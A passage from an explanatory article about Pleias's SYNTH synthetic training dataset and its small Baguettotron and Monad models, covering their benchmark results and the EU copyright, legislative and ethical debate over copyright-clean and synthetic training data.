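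About 20% of the questions in SYNTH are absurd, ambiguous or based on a mistake, and the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. Without these questions, the model would learn that every question has a confident answer. For mathematics, the team took about 3,000 problems, changed the numbers and recalculated the solutions. SYNTH also has exercises in editing, creative writing and answering from sources, but no programming.

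The reasoning is in shorthand, with arrows for logical steps and circles for confidence. *It's All Training* (2026), a later paper from Pleias and several universities, tested whether the circles were related to accuracy. In the three larger models, answers were less accurate when the reasoning contained mostly signs of doubt. In the smallest, Monad, the signs were unrelated to accuracy.

Versions of Gemma 3 12B generated SYNTH, with Qwen 3 8B used for arithmetic. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the examples used to train them, in 81,264 calls. SYNTH therefore passes on some of the abilities of models trained on far more text, and part of its efficiency comes from work that other companies had already paid for.

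Pleias has published several figures for the size of SYNTH, mostly because they count different things:

- The dataset has almost 80 billion tokens in 77.9 million exercises. The Wikipedia text behind it has only about 80 million tokens, a thousandth as many.
- The figure of "less than 200 billion tokens" is the amount each of the first two models read in training. They went through the dataset more than twice.
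- The 50,000 vital articles are the core. Another 8,698 articles on law, medicine, chemistry and similar subjects bring the total to 58,698.

The later paper also mentions 52,183 seed articles when it describes its test of factual accuracy, without explaining the difference.

### Baguettotron and Monad

Pleias trained two models on SYNTH for the launch, Baguettotron with 321 million parameters and Monad with 56 million. Both have unusually many layers, the processing steps that text passes through in sequence. Baguettotron has 80 and Monad has 64. Pleias found that adding layers improved results, and suspects that the extra layers help with text that is dense in reasoning.

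Pleias' *Baguettotron* describes the model as close to Qwen 3 0.6B, which is almost twice as large, on general knowledge, school mathematics and HotPotQA. Pleias' *Monad* reports that the model scores almost 30% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects with four options per question, and 8% on both HotPotQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guessing on MMLU would give 25%, so Monad has learned something, which is remarkable for its size, but its answers aren't reliable.

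Training took little compute. Baguettotron took about 54 hours on 16 H100s, or 864 chip-hours, and Monad's model card lists less than six hours on the same number. The total fits Pleias's claim of under 1,000 chip-hours for the final runs, though the later paper lists 11 hours for Monad, which would bring the total slightly above 1,000. Pleias first put the whole project, including data generation and failed experiments, at 20,000 chip-hours. The later paper reports 16,044, added up from a list of individual jobs. That total is lower even though it covers more models, so the first figure was probably a rough estimate.

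### How much of the result comes from the data?

The later paper also introduced Baguettotron-600M, a model with 594 million parameters. It was trained on 158 billion tokens, about 264 per parameter, far fewer than Qwen 3 0.6B. Its average score was 4.7 percentage points lower than Qwen's across 22 multiple-choice tests, but only 0.7 points lower across eight tests with open-ended questions.

To find out whether SYNTH was responsible, the researchers trained two more copies of this model, one on FineWiki, a version of the English Wikipedia, and the other on FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational documents. These two copies couldn't answer multiple-choice questions at first, so the researchers briefly trained them further on instructions and answer formats.

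| Training data | Multiple choice | Open questions | Chip-hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% | 2,379 |
| FineWiki | 26.1% | 10.2% | about 945 |
| FinePDFs-Edu | 25.1% | 13.5% | about 1,019 |

This is good evidence that the data made the difference, since the models were otherwise identical, but it is less clear which feature of the data was responsible. The SYNTH model was trained to answer questions throughout, while the others had only about 100 million tokens of such training. *It's All Training* argues that more than format is involved, but giving the other models more of this training might have closed some of the gap. The SYNTH model also cost more than twice as much as the others, counting its share of the cost of generating the data but not the calls to Gemini. The extra cost matters less if many developers reuse the dataset.

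The reasoning seems to contribute less than Pleias's original argument implied. When the researchers removed it from SYNTH and retrained the model, the multiple-choice average fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 41.8%. The score on open questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, with large losses on truthfulness and on questions about nuclear science. They did this only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

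To test factual recall, the researchers prompted models for facts about 500 subjects from SYNTH's articles, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. Of the claims that the article could confirm or refute, 79.3% were correct for Baguettotron-600M and 65.7% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The test favours the SYNTH models, since they were trained on data based on these articles.

The researchers tested their largest model on 600 subjects outside the collection. It has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. It declined to answer in 67% of cases, and when it did answer, its accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined in only 7% of cases and was 81% accurate. So the SYNTH model often declines to answer about subjects it hasn't learned, which is useful, but training on web text gives much broader knowledge.

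Developers can partly fix this by adding articles on the subject they need. The team generated about 460 million tokens from telecommunications articles and standards, then trained Baguettotron-600M further on those tokens. Its score on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. For a company that sells specialised data, such a gain may matter more than a general ranking.

### What outside tests show

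Independent tests of the SYNTH models seem scarce. Universal Computing Research's *Small language model evaluation* ranked Baguettotron seventh of 18 small models in mid-2026. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 29.6. Gemma 3 270M scored 38.9, and SmolLM2 135M, with less than half Baguettotron's parameters, scored 37.8. LFM2 350M, which is about the same size as Baguettotron, tied for first with 43.2.

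The test doesn't suit Baguettotron. It measures which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write out its reasoning first. Half of the score comes from common sense, which an encyclopedia rarely explains. But the format alone can't explain the result. Baguettotron scored 56.9 on English grammar, below the 67.5 of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Pleias 1.0, by contrast, did best on grammar. Baguettotron's low grammar score may result from training on so much shorthand and so little ordinary prose.

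Other researchers have tested the broader idea with their own data, with mostly encouraging results. In *building a cognitive core 1*, Saponati trained models with 0.8 billion parameters on mathematical texts and on synthetic rewrites of them. With the rewrites, the models matched the original results after roughly 2.5 to 6 times fewer tokens. The model that wrote the rewrites was no larger than the models being trained, so synthetic data doesn't always have to come from a powerful model. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang et al. (2026) also found that synthetic documents can partly replace a larger collection, giving up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought.

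*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found signs of "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety, in models trained on mixtures that included wholly generated, textbook-style data. SYNTH could carry the same risk because it is also wholly generated, although Pleias ties it to real articles and varies the tasks to prevent this. The published results don't show an obvious collapse, but they come from fairly small models. Pleias doesn't expect the method to produce a "gpt-5 at home", at least not yet. Training larger general-purpose models would require more source articles, harder exercises and programming tasks.

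## Does law or ethics require copyright-clean training?

EU law does not require developers to train only on copyright-clean data. It lets them copy protected works for automated analysis under certain conditions, and courts are still deciding how far that permission goes. Copyright-clean data therefore reduces legal risk, and it is almost the only pretraining data a developer can lawfully publish in full. Openness is a strong ethical argument for using such data, but the benefit to living authors is a weaker one, and Pleias's move to synthetic data has further complicated the ethical case.

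### How Pleias's claims have changed

In December 2024, Pleias described its 1.0 models as the "first fully EU AI Act compliant models", referring to the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In the June 2025 abstract of the Common Corpus paper, Langlais and colleagues made the weaker claim that copyrighted content "hinders the usage of such models under AI legislation". In the 2026 abstract, they wrote only that such content "raises questions".

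By 2026 Pleias was presenting its use of open data largely as protection against changes in the law. For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, a study published by the think tank Open Future, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people from several European AI projects. They report that Pleias sees using data that would be legal under any copyright regime as "regulatory hedging". Its representative was "pretty sure the laws will change, one way or another".

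Pleias's 2024 claim of compliance with the AI Act was premature. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the code of practice meant to explain them was still a first draft when Pleias made the claim. Pleias also cited its toxicity tests as evidence of compliance, but these have nothing to do with copyright.

### What the law requires

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which allow copying for automated analysis without the rights holder's permission. Both require lawful access to the works.

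- Article 3 covers research organisations and heritage institutions that carry out scientific research. They may keep their copies, for example to verify results.
- Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, but rights holders can opt out by reserving this use of their works.

Under Article 4, a company like Pleias that wanted to train on a free news site would first check whether the publisher had opted out, often through robots.txt, a file with instructions for web crawlers. If the publisher hadn't, the company could copy the articles without asking or paying. Mistral relies on this exception. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, quotes Mistral's head of public affairs as saying that the exception allows the company to train.

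Article 53 of the AI Act adds two duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Neither duty bans training on copyrighted text, and a duty to respect opt-outs would make little sense if developers could use only open works.

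Some of Pleias's models may be too small for these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter per token. For Pleias 1.2B, trained on about five trillion tokens, that gives 3.6 × 10²², about a third of the threshold. The 3-billion-parameter model used four times as many chip-hours, so it may have crossed the threshold.

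### What the courts have decided

Whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models is still disputed. Maurel sets out two main objections. Some developers have trained on pirated books, which does not meet the requirement of lawful access. The exception may also conflict with the "three-step test" in international copyright law, which requires an exception to be limited to special cases, not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. Copying millions of works to build a product that competes with them could fail all three conditions.

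Two German rulings from late 2025 reached different results, partly because they concern different stages of model development. In November, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society, against OpenAI, whose models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that the mining exception doesn't cover this copy. In December, a Hamburg appeal court ruled that the non-profit LAION could rely on the mining exceptions when it copied a photograph to build a training dataset. Both rulings were open to further appeal.

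The EU's highest court has not yet settled the question. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked it whether training a chatbot on press articles involves copying in the legal sense, and whether the mining exception applies. As of June 2026, Maurel expected an opinion from the court's advocate general in September and possibly a judgment in early 2027. If the judges read the exception narrowly, many developers would need licences for text they now use freely, and Pleias's caution would look well judged. A broad reading would reduce Pleias's legal advantage, although the company could still publish its data.

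### Is copyright-clean data the safest choice?

Relying on the exceptions can be expensive. Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that PLLuM, a Polish project run by research institutions, and SOOFI, a German consortium, both chose the stricter Article 4 because their open models would also be available for commercial use. They then had to deal with opt-outs, which have no standard form. Some appear in robots.txt, others only in a site's terms of use. One interviewee estimated that searching for all the written opt-outs would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

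Copyright-clean data avoids this work, but it still needs checking, because a wrong licence label doesn't make copying lawful. According to the study, Pleias sees open data as so clear-cut that quality control can be limited to steps such as filtering and removing duplicates. That understates the problem, since Pleias itself needed detailed rules to decide which old books were free of copyright. The Dutch project GPT-NL took only text marked CC0 or CC BY from a web crawl, then checked by hand for pages where the licence covered just an image.

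GPT-NL also left out Wikipedia, because it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation, which would have to carry Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence. If it does, Pleias's release of its 1.0 models under Apache 2.0 would conflict with that licence, because they were trained partly on Wikipedia. GPT-NL wasn't willing to take the risk, even though most people assume that nobody would object to the use of Wikipedia.

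In slides for a December 2025 talk, Langlais also argued that deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, are "fully liable" under current legislation and have no guarantee that a model won't output copyrighted text. The concern about output is reasonable, but "fully liable" is too strong. Article 53 places its duties on providers, and the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in its chatbot's answers, rather than the users who typed the prompts.

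OpenAI both developed and operated that chatbot, so a company that offers a chatbot based on someone else's model could plausibly be liable for the chatbot's output. But the developer could be liable too, and some large AI companies promise to cover their business customers against copyright claims.

### Publishing the training data

Pleias's strongest legal argument concerns publishing training data. Article 4 lets developers make copies and keep them for as long as the analysis requires, but gives them no right to share them. Article 3 lets researchers keep their copies, though it is unclear whether they may share them with colleagues who want to check the results. Langlais pointed out in his slides that most projects that publish everything rely on Hugging Face to host their data in the US, where developers can argue that their copying is fair use.

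This uncertainty affects the HPLT project, which spent €6 million on cleaning web-crawl data and produced 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, it is unclear whether HPLT may legally share the result, so other researchers may have to repeat the work. Common Corpus doesn't have this problem, at least where its licence labels are correct.

Some countries' versions of Article 3 also let researchers share copies for research, and rights holders and libraries can agree to sharing. In June 2026 Slovenia's National Library opened its digitised collection, including works still under copyright, to a team building Slovenian models. In return, the team must give the library the resulting datasets so that it can offer them to other research projects. But neither route lets a developer put protected text online for everyone. A rights holder who agreed to that, and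 to free reuse, would in effect be granting an open licence.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski want the EU to create a legal right to share training data for scientific research. Such a right would help most of the projects they studied and reduce Common Corpus's advantage.

### The ethical case

The ability to publish training data also matters for science, because it lets other researchers look for bias and check whether a model has memorised an answer. Takedowns can prevent this. Besides Books3 and GEITje, Langlais and colleagues mention MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems that Hugging Face removed after a copyright complaint. Open licences would not prevent every withdrawal, though. LAION had to withdraw one of its image datasets after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

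Langlais and colleagues also want to protect the digital commons, the shared stock of freely available knowledge. When developers copy websites without asking, more sites restrict access, which also affects search engines and researchers. By one estimate the paper cites, terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a popular web dataset, by 2024. Heavy traffic from AI crawlers has also led projects that offer free knowledge to add protections that make their sites harder to use. Training on open data doesn't fully avoid this load on servers. For one of its first models, Pleias downloaded more than 10 million PDFs it had found through OpenAlex.

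The argument from consent is less clear. An open licence does give permission, but many people chose theirs before language models were common and may not have expected this use. Someone who put a lecture on YouTube under CC BY in 2012 probably wanted others to share it and credit them, but a model trained on the transcript will usually not credit anyone. For public-domain works, nobody is left to consent, so the argument is instead that society deliberately limits how long copyright lasts.

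The licence labels in Common Corpus help with traceability, but they don't show whether an author wants AI companies to train on the work. Developers would need separate records of those preferences.

### Who benefits?

Living authors may object that they earn nothing from copyright-clean training. A model trained on old novels can still write stories that compete with theirs, and its developer doesn't need to buy a licence from them. Neither the Common Corpus paper nor Langlais's slides discuss paying authors. Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe an alternative at GPT-NL, which combined open data with texts from Dutch data providers. The providers share the model's revenue in proportion to how much data they contributed and how much of it the project used.

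Licensing agreements are hard to scale. PLLuM needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and the licensed material made up only a small share of its training data. In France, Maurel found only a few agreements, mostly with the press, such as OpenAI's with Le Monde and Mistral's with the news agency AFP. If only large companies can afford licences, a rule that makes everyone pay could leave small developers with less data than larger competitors.

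The Open Source Initiative's *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI* makes a related objection. It praises Common Corpus as a research achievement but warns that public-domain text will never match the size of proprietary collections. If lawmakers decide that such text is enough, they might tighten copyright, which would help large rights holders and the technology companies that can pay them. The article instead favours Open Future and Creative Commons' proposal for a shared collection of books for AI training.

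The article responded to the first release of Common Corpus, which contained only works whose copyright had expired. The dataset now includes recent science, code and government records. This partly addresses the concern about old text, but not the one about scale, because leading developers train on many times more data. The political concern also remains. Pleias has shown that a company can train useful small models on open text, but that does not justify requiring every developer to do so.

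### Does synthetic data count as copyright-clean?

Pleias also uses synthetic data to address data scarcity. But the Google and Alibaba models that generated its SYNTH dataset are not copyright-clean, so it is debatable whether their output is.

Langlais argued in his December 2025 slides that copyright protects original expression, so the output of a well-designed pipeline has no author and is in the public domain by default. Pleias also attributes and republishes the Wikipedia articles behind the exercises. In its announcement of SYNTH, Pleias concluded that combining open source texts with unrestricted model output solves the problem of publication in most jurisdictions.

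The argument about authorship is largely sound for new text, because EU copyright requires a human author's own intellectual creation. But it doesn't cover sentences a model copies from someone else. If Gemma had memorised a passage from a recent novel and wrote it into an exercise, the novelist would still hold the copyright. SYNTH's close connection to Wikipedia makes such copying less likely in factual exercises than in creative writing. However, an exercise that closely follows a Wikipedia paragraph may be an adaptation under CC BY-SA rather than a public-domain text.

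A model's terms can also restrict how developers use its output. Pleias named Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as models that no longer have such restrictions, but it made SYNTH mainly with Google's models, which do. The terms for Gemma 3 attach conditions to models that developers train on its output to perform similarly. The terms for Gemini forbid developers to use it to build competing models, although Baguettotron is so small that it hardly competes with Gemini.

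OCRonos, the correction tool based on Llama 3, raises a similar question for Common Corpus, because Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using its output to improve other large language models. How much this matters depends on how much of the corpus OCRonos corrected. These are contractual issues between Pleias and the model developers, so they probably don't affect people who reuse the datasets.

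The ethical problem is harder to solve. If it is wrong to train on authors' work without their consent, it is at least questionable to benefit from that training by using Gemini's output. SYNTH is also only partly traceable, because a reader can trace an exercise to a Wikipedia article but not to the texts from which Gemma learned to write and reason. Anyone can inspect and republish SYNTH, which makes it more open than most training sets, but it is open data in a weaker sense than a scanned book from 1870.

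### Pleias in the policy debate

Langlais helped to write *Towards best practices for open datasets for LLM training* (2025), which grew out of a meeting organised by Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI. Its six recommendations go beyond copyright and include useful documentation, respect for the preferences of people who publish text, and cooperation with local communities. Langlais and his colleagues also warn developers against using openly licensed data without regard to its quality. Common Corpus follows much of this advice, though a licence field only partly records people's preferences.

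By December 2025 Langlais sounded disappointed with the response. In a talk, he showed a slide headed "Reality hit" that read, "Most people don't care (even regulators)". He then presented synthetic data as a better reason for openness. Developers need specialised, well-documented sources to generate good exercises, so they have a practical incentive to cooperate. This fits Pleias's commercial shift towards data products, since customers may pay for data that improves their models even if they don't care about copyright.

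On 8 April 2026 the French Senate unanimously passed a bill, proposed by Senator Laure Darcos, meant to help rights holders who can't see what AI companies trained on. Under the bill, if evidence in a civil case made it plausible that an AI provider had used a protected work, the court would presume that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise. That evidence could be a chatbot answer that closely resembles the work.

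The bill wouldn't require copyright-clean training. It would create a presumption that a provider used a work, and the provider could probably still argue that the mining exception allowed that use. A developer that publishes all its training data could more easily prove that it didn't use a work. For a model trained on SYNTH, that proof might be less complete, because nobody outside Google can check what Gemma was trained on.

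In committee, the deputy Éric Bothorel proposed an amendment, *Amendement N° AC9* (2026), to exempt providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee rejected it and approved the bill unchanged. Mistral and Afnum, a digital industry association, were still campaigning against the bill in November, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026).

The bill has since stalled in the National Assembly. Deputies ran out of time for it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). On 18 November the culture committee adopted a compromise amendment, but the next day deputies again failed to reach the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026). The far-right Rassemblement National had filed a series of further amendments, which Burnod described as an attempt to slow the bill down (*PPL Darcos*, 2026). It is unclear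 whether Pleias gave evidence to parliament or has taken a position on the bill.
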